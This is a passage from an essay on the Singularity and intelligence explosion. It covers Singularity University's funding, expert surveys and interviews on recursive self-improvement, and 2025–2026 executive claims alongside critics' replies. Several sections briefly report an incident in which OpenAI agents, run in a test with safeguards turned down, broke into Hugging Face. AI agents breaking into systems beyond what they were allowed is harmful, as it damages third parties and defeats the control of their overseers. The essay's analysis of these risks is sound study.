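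A critical blog post from the following month, mathbabe's *Singularity Institute and Google* (2013), pointed to the close relationship between Google's leaders and the Singularity movement. The post cites a 2010 *New York Times* article about the opening of the "Singularity Institute", but the article was about Singularity University. The institute, a separate organisation that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had founded ten years earlier, focused on how to make a superintelligent machine safe, while the university taught executives and students how to use new technology. The two shared an audience, and Singularity University took over the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2012. Vinge gave a talk on group minds at the university that year.

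### What became of the school

After Google, Singularity University also attracted Cisco, Genentech, Nokia and Autodesk as corporate founders and General Electric as a corporate partner, according to the Center for Public Integrity. It became a business when the original organisation gave way to the Singularity Education Group, a California benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that also commits itself to a public purpose. By 2017 it was charging executives $14,000 for a week's course, according to MIT Technology Review's *For $14,000, a Weeklong Firehose of Silicon Valley Kool-Aid*. One of these executives, an IT manager at the World Bank, valued the school because she thought it faced up to technological change in a way governments did not.

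In February 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that the school had lost Google's funding and had dealt with allegations of assault and fraud (in print as McBride, 2018, *Future U Has A Dark Past*). Rob Nail, the school's chief executive, disputed parts of the story in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (2018). He wrote that Google had reduced its funding for the summer programme because the school had decided months earlier to postpone and redesign it, and that Google was still paying for another of the school's programmes, which supported new companies. He attributed the loss of fourteen jobs to the postponement, not to Google. He also wrote that many of the accusations concerned an earlier organisation and people who had since left, and that outside audits had found the school's employment practices sound.

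Nail was defending his own company, but his account and *Businessweek*'s agree that Google had cut its support for the summer programme. In November 2019, Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits* quoted a Bloomberg report that the school had lost an annual grant from Google and had faced allegations of sexual assault, embezzlement and discrimination. Nail was leaving, and the school planned to cut staff. The grant was annual, so Google had given the school more than its founding gift of 2009.

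NASA's role changed less. *The Singularity and Me* (Eklof, 2018) is a Unitarian minister's account of a week's course taken in November 2018 with more than 90 company executives from 34 countries. The course was still held on the NASA Research Park campus. The lease had continued after the first reports of assault and fraud and after Google's cut to the summer programme, as one would expect if NASA was mainly a landlord.

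Neither the start nor the end of Google's grant is good evidence about whether the Singularity hypothesis is true. None of the reported reasons for ending it concerned Kurzweil's forecasts, and Google continued to employ him.

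## What scientists say when they are asked

NASA's lease and Google's grant reveal little about what anyone at either institution believed about the Singularity. Asking people directly reveals more, though the results depend on who answers and how the question is worded. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, claims that scientists have predicted recursive self-improvement for "many decades". Good and Solomonoff did predict it, but most of the scientists who gave their views in 2008 and 2009 were doubtful.

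Pollsters have usually asked when AI will match people, and less often whether runaway progress would follow. The predicted dates have shifted by more than a decade since 2016, but opinion on runaway progress had hardly changed by 2023.

### A magazine and a scientific society

IEEE Spectrum, the engineers' magazine that later mocked Singularity University, published a special report on the Singularity in June 2008. In the lead article, *Waiting for the Rapture*, the journalist Glenn Zorpette explained that the editors had invited articles mostly from people who had neither embraced nor rejected the idea in public. Zorpette himself dismissed Kurzweil's hope of living indefinitely, writing that "the emperor isn't wearing anything, for heaven's sake."

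Zorpette complained that the debate was too fixated on avoiding death, but several of the articles he introduced were about consciousness and whether people could upload their minds. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, for example, expected conscious machines eventually but thought scientists were a very long way from building one. An intelligence explosion needs neither consciousness nor uploading, so their doubts are barely relevant to whether one will happen.

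The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected machines to become smarter gradually, over many generations, and strongly suspected that none would be truly intelligent before 2030. The subtitle of *Singular Simplicity* (2008), by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, calls the story of the Singularity "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong".

The magazine also collected short answers from well-known scientists, engineers and investors in *Tech Luminaries Address the Singularity*. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming singularity. Douglas Hofstadter, who studies how computers might model thought, doubted it would happen in the next couple of centuries. John Casti, who built computer simulations of human systems, thought the idea was scientifically sound and questioned only when it would happen. Gordon Bell, a computer designer at Microsoft, basically supported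 it but could not see how one phase of exponential growth would lead to the next.

Gordon Moore's answer is the most striking, because Vinge and Kurzweil had both relied on the trend in computer hardware that he made famous. He called himself a sceptic and added, "I don't know why I feel that way." An editor chose all these people, so their answers don't show what share of scientists agreed with them.

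The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, made a more systematic attempt. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel in 2008 to consider the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell, all prominent in machine learning or robotics. The panel worked by email and telephone for several months and met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009.

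In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", about a "coming singularity" and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The group that studied these outcomes suggested telling the public that they were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

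Some members nevertheless wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its possible forms, so that technical work could establish how likely each one was. The request was sensible because Good's argument depends on how hard the next improvement in AI would be, and the interim report contains no estimate of this. The chairs' main evidence was the field's progress, which had been steady and, according to many researchers, disappointingly slow.

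The panel's members knew more about AI than almost anyone else, so their scepticism deserves weight as a record of expert opinion in 2009. But the report doesn't include a vote or the number of members who disagreed. Horvitz and Selman also mention that some members thought non-experts felt a sense of urgency at the time, which they illustrated with Kurzweil's book and the film based on it. So part of the panel's purpose was to answer outsiders whom most members considered alarmist.

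### When will machines match people?

According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), the AI pioneer Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series at University College London in 1972, and most expected human-level machine intelligence to take at least fifty years. In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and colleagues surveyed 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work. Most expected human-level AI within decades, but people who attend such a conference are unusually likely to think AGI is possible.

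*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a much larger survey from 2012 and 2013 that had the same problem. Müller and Bostrom contacted 549 people from four groups: people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two AGI events in Oxford, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of these, 170 (31%) replied. The response rate was 65% at the AGI events but only 10% among the Greek researchers, so people from the AGI events made up more than two fifths of the respondents.

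Half the respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey thought there was at least an even chance that, by 2040, a machine could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Among the 29 of the 100 most cited authors who replied, the median year for an even chance was 2050. The median estimates for all respondents were a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. For the most cited authors, they were 5% and 50%. Thirty years is a long time for an intelligence explosion, so the two-year estimates are more relevant, and both are low.

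Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had served on the AAAI panel, thought Bostrom's work had made the public too afraid of AI. He reported the results of his own survey in *No, the Experts Don’t Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (MIT Technology Review, 2016). AAAI asked its fellows, leading researchers whom it has honoured with that title, when they expected superintelligence. Eighty replied, a response rate of 41%. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to twenty-five years, 67.5% expected it in more than twenty-five years, and 25% thought it would never arrive. Etzioni concluded that 92.5% of the respondents considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

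That conclusion depends on combining the last two groups. Kurzweil, who expected the Singularity in 2045, would also have had to choose "more than twenty-five years". Etzioni did not ask about danger, despite the article's title. Three quarters of the fellows expected superintelligence at some point, but the survey did not measure whether they expected it to come suddenly.

### Is the explosion argument "broadly correct"?

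In 2016, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked researchers what they thought of the intelligence explosion argument. It emailed people who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences and offered to pay them for taking part, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Of 1,634 researchers, 352 (21%) replied.

AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely it was that a particular argument was "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and within five years this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast.

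| Answer | Probability | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely | 81–100% | 12% |
| Likely | 61–80% | 17% |
| About even | 41–60% | 21% |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 0–20% | 26% |

The respondents were almost evenly spread, with a few more on the sceptical side. Using the middle of each range, the average probability is about 43%. Half called the argument unlikely or quite unlikely, and the other half gave it a probability above 40%. A one-line summary of this survey can mislead because someone could cite the first figure to show that experts reject the explosion, or the second to show that they accept it.

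The question is also conditional, so even if every researcher answered "quite likely", that would not mean they expected an explosion soon. A researcher can consider the argument sound and still think AI systems will not do nearly all research until the twenty-second century.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the answers to the explosion questions "remained remarkably stable". The table shows these answers beside the dates for human-level AI. The last two columns give the median probability that AI will be vastly better than people within two years and within thirty years of reaching the human level.

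| Survey | Replies (response rate) | Even chance of human-level AI | Vastly better within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 10% | 75% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 10% | 60% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 10% | 60% |

The first row is not strictly comparable with the others. AI Impacts defined human-level AI as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, whereas Müller and Bostrom required only typical human performance in most jobs. In each AI Impacts survey, only some respondents answered the questions on an intelligence explosion (about 300 in 2023).

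Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became famous, researchers' median forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier. Their median answer on the explosion argument stayed at "about even", and their estimate of the chance of a leap within two years stayed at 10%. This makes sense if they treated the new systems as evidence of what AI could do, but not of how hard the next improvements would be. A model's ability to write good essays is weak evidence about whether research returns are high enough for a runaway loop.

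The dates depend heavily on wording. In 2023, researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the median answer was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and a gap of almost seventy years suggests that many respondents did not have a settled forecast. Answers to the explosion questions may be just as sensitive to wording.

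In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed its panel of experts and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, by 2047. The survey counted a system as AGI only if it outdid a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly not physical.

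These dates are for AGI, but they also indicate that most of the panel evidently did not expect an explosion within the next few years. Superintelligence would easily meet that definition of AGI, so someone who expected an explosion that soon would hardly choose 2050. The institute warns that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so the late dates are not strong evidence that an explosion is far off.

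### Twenty-five interviews

Surveys show how opinion divides, but not why. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 people invited. The interviews took place between August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profit organisations.

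Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given by 18, was that it would amplify every other risk. Seventeen feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Six worried that whoever automated research first could gain a lead nobody else could close.

Nearly all the participants thought recursive self-improvement was possible. Field and colleagues write in one passage that only two clearly dismissed it, and in another that all but one accepted the possibility. But 16 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, so many of the 20 participants out of 25 who considered automated research an urgent risk must also have doubted that it would lead to an explosion. These views are consistent, because people can take a risk seriously without expecting the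 worst outcome. The figure of 20 measures how many were concerned, not how many expected an explosion.

The technical doubts resembled those in the published debate. Eleven interviewees discussed limits on computing power, though some thought engineers could overcome them, and five thought data might run short. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. A doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even people with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. A model that learns what is typical in its data might be particularly bad at recognising the exceptional ideas.

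One company researcher defended the word "singularity", though he knew people mock it. He thought of it as an event horizon because he could not picture a world with a system that improved itself so rapidly. Vinge had used the term in the same sense at a symposium in Ohio more than thirty years earlier.

Field and colleagues read participants a definition of an intelligence explosion that required each generation of AI to arrive faster than the last but then described the result as "exponential growth". Participants who accepted the idea may therefore have pictured quite different curves.

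### Companies and universities

The clearest division was between company and university researchers. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement of existing systems. University researchers more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. But a professor saw no obstacle to automating his doctoral students' work, and a company researcher expected only gradual change.

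Each group had an explanation for the other's views. Company researchers emphasised first-hand experience. One, who had since left his company, said people inside remembered what the systems could do two and four years earlier and the objections that had later proved false. Company staff also discussed self-improvement regularly and said their leaders encouraged this. A doctoral student, by contrast, doubted that most AI researchers thought about the problem.

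The sceptics pointed out that companies have reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. People at the companies said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the leading companies. University researchers described a culture that rewards criticism after decades of broken promises about AI. One professor said that a colleague who doesn't criticise seems not to know enough. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics feared losing their funding.

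Most of these explanations concern why people hold a belief, which does not determine whether it is true. First-hand experience does bear on whether it is true, because company researchers work with models that outsiders have not seen. Their advantage may grow, since half of the 20 interviewees with a clear view on the matter expected companies to keep for themselves models that could speed up AI research. But the researchers described fast progress, which does not establish that each improvement makes the next one easier. The programmers in METR's trial also had first-hand experience of AI tools, yet they misjudged whether the tools made them faster.

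Field and colleagues also heard of scepticism outside the United States. A professor from China said that people there, including those who replied to him on the social network Weibo, thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away. He said Chinese AI companies were mainly interested in applications that make money. Several interviewees reported similar doubts in Europe, particularly Germany and Britain. The researchers call this evidence speculative, since it consists of a few people's impressions of their colleagues.

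The study has larger limits. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers with terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through workshops on subjects that included self-improving models. The other ten came from recommendations and from contacts made through MATS, a training programme for AI safety research that also funded the study. The researchers sought dissenters, but people recruited this way had probably thought about an intelligence explosion far more than most of their colleagues. Five of the nine academics were doctoral students, so the division between company and university researchers may partly reflect seniority. Only one researcher developed the categories for analysing the transcripts, and the team used Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts.

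For these reasons the study cannot show what share of AI researchers expect an explosion, and Field and colleagues do not claim that it does. It is much better evidence of the reasons researchers give and of what would change their minds. One company researcher was watching for a time horizon of 40 hours, which is longer than METR can yet measure reliably. A doctoral student set a harder test, in which an AI system would have to propose a new way of improving models after their main training and show that it worked on a large model. A researcher at a big technology company wanted to see models get better at judging research ideas in fields they had not been trained on.

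### Why new evidence may not settle the dispute

In July 2025, shortly before those interviews, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed day-and-a-half workshop on automated AI research with people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues published the findings in January 2026 as *When AI Builds AI*.

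The participants agreed on more than the public debate suggests. They agreed that companies already used their best models to help build better ones, and most expected this use to grow. They also broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that governments and companies should start preparing for one, but they disagreed widely about how likely it was.

Toner and colleagues found that people often talked past one another because they imagined the research process differently. They describe four models:

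- **Explosion.** AI systems do a growing share of the work, and the gain in productivity rises from perhaps 20% to tenfold and then a hundredfold. Faster progress soon removes whatever bottlenecks remain.
- **Fizzle.** AI systems also take over more and more of the work, but capabilities level off fairly early, as in Yudkowsky's scenario of the same name.
- **Amdahl's law.** In this model, named after a computer-science rule about bottlenecks, AI systems write the code and run the experiments, but people still have to devise new research programmes, which limits the overall pace.
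- **Expanding pie.** Whenever AI systems take over one kind of task, researchers find that further progress needs a new kind of human contribution. Progress may be very fast, but people remain essential.

At first these models make much the same prediction, that AI systems will do more of the work. Toner and colleagues therefore doubt that evidence can decide between the fast and slow views in advance, since each side can explain away results that seem to contradict it. For example, the AI models of 2025 struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could treat this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict a rapid recovery. When AI systems automate more research tasks, people who expect fast progress can count that as momentum, while those who expect slow progress can answer that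 the tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so the next ones will be harder.

Progress toward automating AI research is also hard to measure. Toner and colleagues arrange AI research as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, then running experiments, then having ideas, and finally setting the direction of research. Tests existed for the bottom two rungs, but the group knew of none for the top two. Full automation requires AI systems to master the top rungs, so clear evidence that it is coming might appear only shortly before it happens. They suggest watching how long AI systems take to get from one rung to the next.

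The problem of interpretation applies mainly to evidence about how much work AI systems do. If a company added artificial researchers but no chips and published the effect on its progress, both sides would find the result harder to explain away.

Participants also disagreed about what would follow if AI research became automated. Some thought it obvious that an AI system good enough to do AI research would be good at nearly everything. Others expected a lag before it could do much in other fields, which could give governments some time to respond.

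### Who has changed their mind

Bart Selman, co-chair of the AAAI panel, wrote in *Intelligence Explosion*, an undated set of slides, that the mood among "a good fraction of AI researchers" changed within about five years of the panel, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear after more than fifty years of attempts. He added that researchers had not foreseen the success of neural networks, which many had given up on. That surprise should reduce confidence in the panel's scepticism and in later expert forecasts of any kind.

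Hofstadter had told *IEEE Spectrum* that the Singularity was probably centuries away, but in a 2023 interview he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon eclipse human beings. The same year, Geoffrey Hinton told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Like the researchers Selman described, both men changed their views because AI systems had become more capable. Those advances are a good reason to expect human-level AI sooner, but a weaker reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards.

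Opinion about an intelligence explosion itself may have changed later. Hinton has said that many researchers at the frontier of AI have only recently come to expect one. The AI Impacts surveys cannot be used to check this, because the stable answers end in 2023 and come from conference authors in general rather than frontier researchers.

Horvitz's change is the easiest to document. In 2009 he and Selman reported the panel's scepticism, along with its advice to reassure the public. In 2014 he launched a hundred-year study of AI, whose roots he traces to the panel in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014). In September 2026 he and 21 co-authors urged governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion.

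The 2009 report gives the panel's overall opinion, not Horvitz's own, and the 2026 paper claims only that an explosion is consistent with the evidence, so the two documents don't show that he went from disbelief to belief. But the advice changed a great deal: the panel wanted scientists to explain why the radical outcomes were unlikely, whereas Horvitz and his co-authors now want governments to develop ways of constraining one of them.

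Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has not joined them. In September 2026 the French magazine *Alliancy* reported his view that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. This view does not rule out an intelligence explosion driven by another kind of AI. If he is right, though, the language models that have changed many of his colleagues' minds will stop improving before they can do AI research without people.

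## How company leaders and governments took up the idea in 2025 and 2026

While AI researchers still disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion was, several technology executives began to say publicly that the Singularity had started, though they meant different things by the word. The statements in the table come from *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; *Import AI 477* (2026), the text of a lecture by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and three press reports, Kahn's *Welcome to the singularity* (2026), Shivam's *AI singularity explained* and Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026).

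| Speaker | Date | Claim | What the speaker seems to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | June 2025 | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" | A gradual change in which people use AI to build better AI |
| Elon Musk, xAI | January 2026 | "We have entered the singularity" | Not stated |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Humanity is "in the foothills of the singularity" | An event still to come |
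| Sam Altman | July 2026 | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Superintelligence is no longer a distant dream |
| Patrick and John Collison, Stripe | August 2026 | The world entered the Singularity on 1 January | People start companies faster, and the companies grow faster |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | October 2026 | "The singularity is here" | AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep up |

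Good's condition was a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and Vinge's was greater-than-human intelligence driving progress. An engineer could in principle check whether a system meets either condition. Shivam makes the same point about recursive self-improvement, since a system either is or isn't building its successor without a person directing the work. The speakers in the table described rapid change, and people can disagree indefinitely about when that began. None of them named a system that builds its successor without human direction.

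### Altman's gentle Singularity

Altman wrote in his essay that some scientists already said they were two or three times as productive as before, and that progress would look very different if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he said it was not the same as an AI system rewriting its own code without people. Fortune (2025) understood him to mean researchers who use AI to develop better AI. On that description, people still do the designing, as they did when engineers first used computers to lay out chips.

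Altman also said that growth would speed up again if people built the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way and those robots could then run the mines, trucks and plants that make more robots and chips. He presented this loop as a possibility, not as something under way. It is close to the kind of explosion that needs AI to expand chip production.

The phrase "past the event horizon" comes from Vinge's comparison with a black hole. Vinge meant that nobody can see beyond the horizon, but Altman used the phrase without that meaning. He went on to forecast systems with novel insights in 2026, useful robots in 2027, and people who still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s.

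Altman wrote that life still felt normal because "the singularity happens bit by bit", along an exponential curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential curve looks like that from every point on it, so this appearance cannot show that anything has started. The same is true of Kurzweil's "knee". Altman's "one smooth curve" also fits the accelerating change school rather than the intelligence explosion school.

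He left out these limits thirteen months later, on an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July 2026. "This is the moment," he said, recalling that he and his colleagues used to discuss it over lunch without being serious. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported that Altman believed AI had reached a threshold at which it "can improve itself", but none of the remarks it quoted contain that claim. The article therefore presented Altman as announcing Good's loop, although in the only detailed account he had published, he denied that the loop was running by itself.

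### Musk, Hassabis and Stripe

Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July 2026, but did not say what would have to be true for the claim to be correct. The post came three days before the podcast, although Shivam describes Musk as endorsing Altman's framing. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Musk was replying to a post about recent AI advances, including the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He had said much the same in January, and the AI critic Gary Marcus traces his similar remarks back to 2017.

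Hassabis was more cautious. After Google's developer conference in May, he spoke of the foothills of the Singularity and called the progress of current AI agents a dress rehearsal. Both phrases place the Singularity in the future, as Good and Vinge did, but don't indicate how far off it is. Shivam also counts among the declarations a March remark by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, that AGI was effectively here already. Huang's claim was about AI matching people, not about runaway progress.

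The Collison brothers, who founded the payments company Stripe, told investors in an August letter that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity", and that they had been running the company on that basis. They admitted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Kahn reports the figures behind the letter: since January, the number of companies incorporated through a Stripe service had more than doubled, new sign-ups had risen 50% in a year, and the typical new customer was earning 50% more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage.

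These numbers come from one firm, which may simply have become more popular with founders, but census data show a similar pattern, with a 20% rise in one-person firms since 2025 and roughly flat formation of larger firms. This is probably because AI tools let one person do work that used to need staff. Cheap tools could have that effect even if AI progress stopped, so while the figures are good evidence that AI has changed how people start businesses, they reveal almost nothing about whether machines are improving machines.

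### Clark at the International Monetary Fund

The most formal declaration came on 17 October 2026, when Clark gave the Per Jacobsson lecture at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok. The lecture is a regular event named after a former head of the fund. Clark called his "Inside the Event Horizon" and gave it to economists, bankers and officials.

Clark used "the Singularity" to mean a future in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up. He quoted Vinge's prediction that progress will become far more rapid "when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress". But Clark's own definition requires only that AI cause fast progress, not that it exceed human intelligence.

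Clark began with the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues had measured, which he thought AI might now change. Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. AI systems had helped to propose solutions to famous mathematical problems, often supplying the central insight. Biologists had used AI to design viruses from scratch, and some drugs designed largely by AI were already in trials. AI systems were also beginning to operate laboratory equipment remotely, which could reduce the delay that experiments cause.

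The examples support the claim that AI can contribute to research in several fields. They don't show that science as a whole has sped up, and Clark placed that change "in the coming years". So by his own definition, he had evidence of a possible cause but only a forecast of the effect. Elsewhere in the text he referred to "the first signs" that AI could do science at the frontier and to "the early stages" of the Singularity. These claims are easier to defend than "The singularity is here".

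Clark had stayed closer to Good's argument in May. His *Import AI 458* (2026) described a system that "may be smart enough to develop its own successor", which he wrote would set off recursive self-improvement. He thought then that companies might soon be able to build one. When he announced the Singularity in October, he said only that AI "is contributing to its own development", which had been true for some time. That claim did not require any system to have crossed the threshold he described in May.

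In his *Fortune* feature of 21 November, Kahn took the same step for the whole industry. He defined the Singularity as a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up. He wrote that whether it had arrived might be a matter of interpretation, but that the acceleration was "not up for debate". Under a definition this loose, anyone who agrees that AI is changing things quickly has accepted most of the claim.

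### Marcus goes through the definitions

Marcus responded within days of Altman's podcast. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he complained that none of the executives had defined the word. He then took several common definitions and argued that the world had not met any of them.

Marcus wrote that people can still switch AI systems off, so the Singularity has not arrived in the sense of technology growing beyond human control. The attack on Hugging Face began when someone at OpenAI launched a test with the usual safeguards turned down, and a physical barrier would have stopped it. The merging of people with computers, which Kurzweil expects, plainly hasn't happened. Marcus also did not think the future had become impossible to foresee. To test Good's definition, he used ten tasks from a bet he had made eighteen months earlier with the policy researcher Miles Brundage,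 each meant to show whether AI could equal the best human experts. By his count, current systems could do no more than two.

He was judging his own bet, and he scored the systems before October, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers written by an unreleased model. A more generous judge might score them higher today. But even a system that had mastered five of the ten tasks would fall well short of Good's machine.

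Marcus's point about control is less convincing. A company that can shut a system down afterwards does not necessarily control what the system does while it is running, and Marcus granted that AI is poorly controlled. He also cited employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehired. This counts against claims of sudden abundance, but employment would be slow to change in response to an explosion that began inside a few laboratories. Marcus expected no Singularity this decade and doubted that any single moment would ever deserve the name. He considered Hassabis's word "foothills" safer.

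### What other experts told the press

*Business Insider* asked several researchers about Altman's claim, and Shivam reports their answers. Stuart Russell said he didn't believe the threshold had been met and didn't think Altman believed it either. Altman had said the month before that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If humans still do most of that research in 2026, machines are not yet designing their successors. This objection is strong because it relies on Altman's own forecast. Yampolskiy said more generally that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

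Bostrom compared the moment to falling into a black hole, where a traveller may be unable to tell from the inside when she crosses the boundary. He saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, since present systems cannot keep learning after their training. His comparison sometimes helps people who say the Singularity has begun, because it would explain why nobody noticed. It also means that nobody, including Altman, is in a position to announce the crossing.

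Two other objections miss Good's argument, which doesn't require AI to have desires, set its own goals or sustain itself. A machine that designed a better machine every month because its owners told it to would still produce an intelligence explosion. The economist Ajay Agrawal said that AI systems "do not want anything", and Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told *Fortune* that a real Singularity would involve AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself.

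The one person who agreed with Altman made a similar mistake in the opposite direction. James Barrat, who has written for years about the dangers of AI, cited the Hugging Face attack as proof that AI had "slipped from our control". But a program can get out of control without improving itself. In 1988 a graduate student's experimental worm, which could not improve itself, spread across the early Internet much faster than he intended.

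Shivam thought the pace of new releases was the clearest sign of acceleration. At Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 came out 444 days after Claude 3 Opus, but the company released its next leading model only 186 days later and another 73 days after that. Each gap was about 40% of the one before, which resembles the shrinking intervals that Vinge described. If that ratio had held, the next two gaps would have been about 29 and 12 days, but through 2026 they averaged roughly 60. Shivam acknowledges that a release is also a poor unit, because a company can split the same improvement across more versions.

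### Whether a gradual process needs a starting date

Altman's essay contains the best reply to these critics. If the change is gradual, no single day separates the time before the Singularity from the time after it, so critics can't expect anyone to name one. Clark seems to agree, since he wrote that people "may quibble over the details" of a process he considered evident.

The reply is partly right. Historians still argue about when the Industrial Revolution began, but they don't conclude that it never happened. They can point to output per person, which had barely risen for centuries and then kept rising. A gradual intelligence explosion would similarly show up as shrinking doubling times, which the measurements of 2025 and 2026 do not yet establish. Even if Altman and Clark can't name a starting date, they should still say how fast a particular quantity would have to grow for them to be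 right. Clark named the pace of science but gave no measurement of it, and Altman's smooth exponential would look the same whether or not AI was speeding up its own development.

Quiroz-Gutierrez notices another problem with Altman's account. People can treat every new AI ability as further evidence that the transformation has arrived, so only an end to progress would count against the claim.

People may also be starting to use the older technical term, "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), more loosely. After OpenAI published two pieces about it on the same day in September, the programmer Willison (2026) wrote that he thought "RSI" was "their new AGI". He noted that one of the pieces never spelled out the abbreviation. OpenAI was describing agents that help its researchers, while Good's loop begins when the machines take over the design work.

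### A claimed proof in November

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Two days later Musk wrote "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). He had announced the Singularity at least twice already that year, including in January, so he was probably using the word to express amazement at the news.

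LeCun disputed the claim that superintelligence had arrived, pointing out that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn with about 20 hours of practice. This is a fair objection to a claim of unequivocal superintelligence, because such a system should be able to do practically everything people do with their minds. The objection matters less for an intelligence explosion, because an AI system could become an outstanding AI researcher without being able to drive.

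Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* called the proof unverified, and Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* stated that the hypothesis remained unsolved. The Outlook India article also described a more modest result, in which an unreleased version of Claude raised a related mathematical bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two mathematicians had examined that work, and a computer could check its proof. A correct proof of the full hypothesis would be a major mathematical achievement, but one that involved a mathematician, and it would leave the returns to AI research as uncertain as before.

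Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, reacted on the same day as Musk but in different terms, writing, "Superintelligence is arriving." He expected forthcoming models to be able to automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, so he kept Good's threshold but placed it in the future. He warned that people could lose control of the process and asked the industry to question its assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

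### Calls to slow down, and pauses for other reasons

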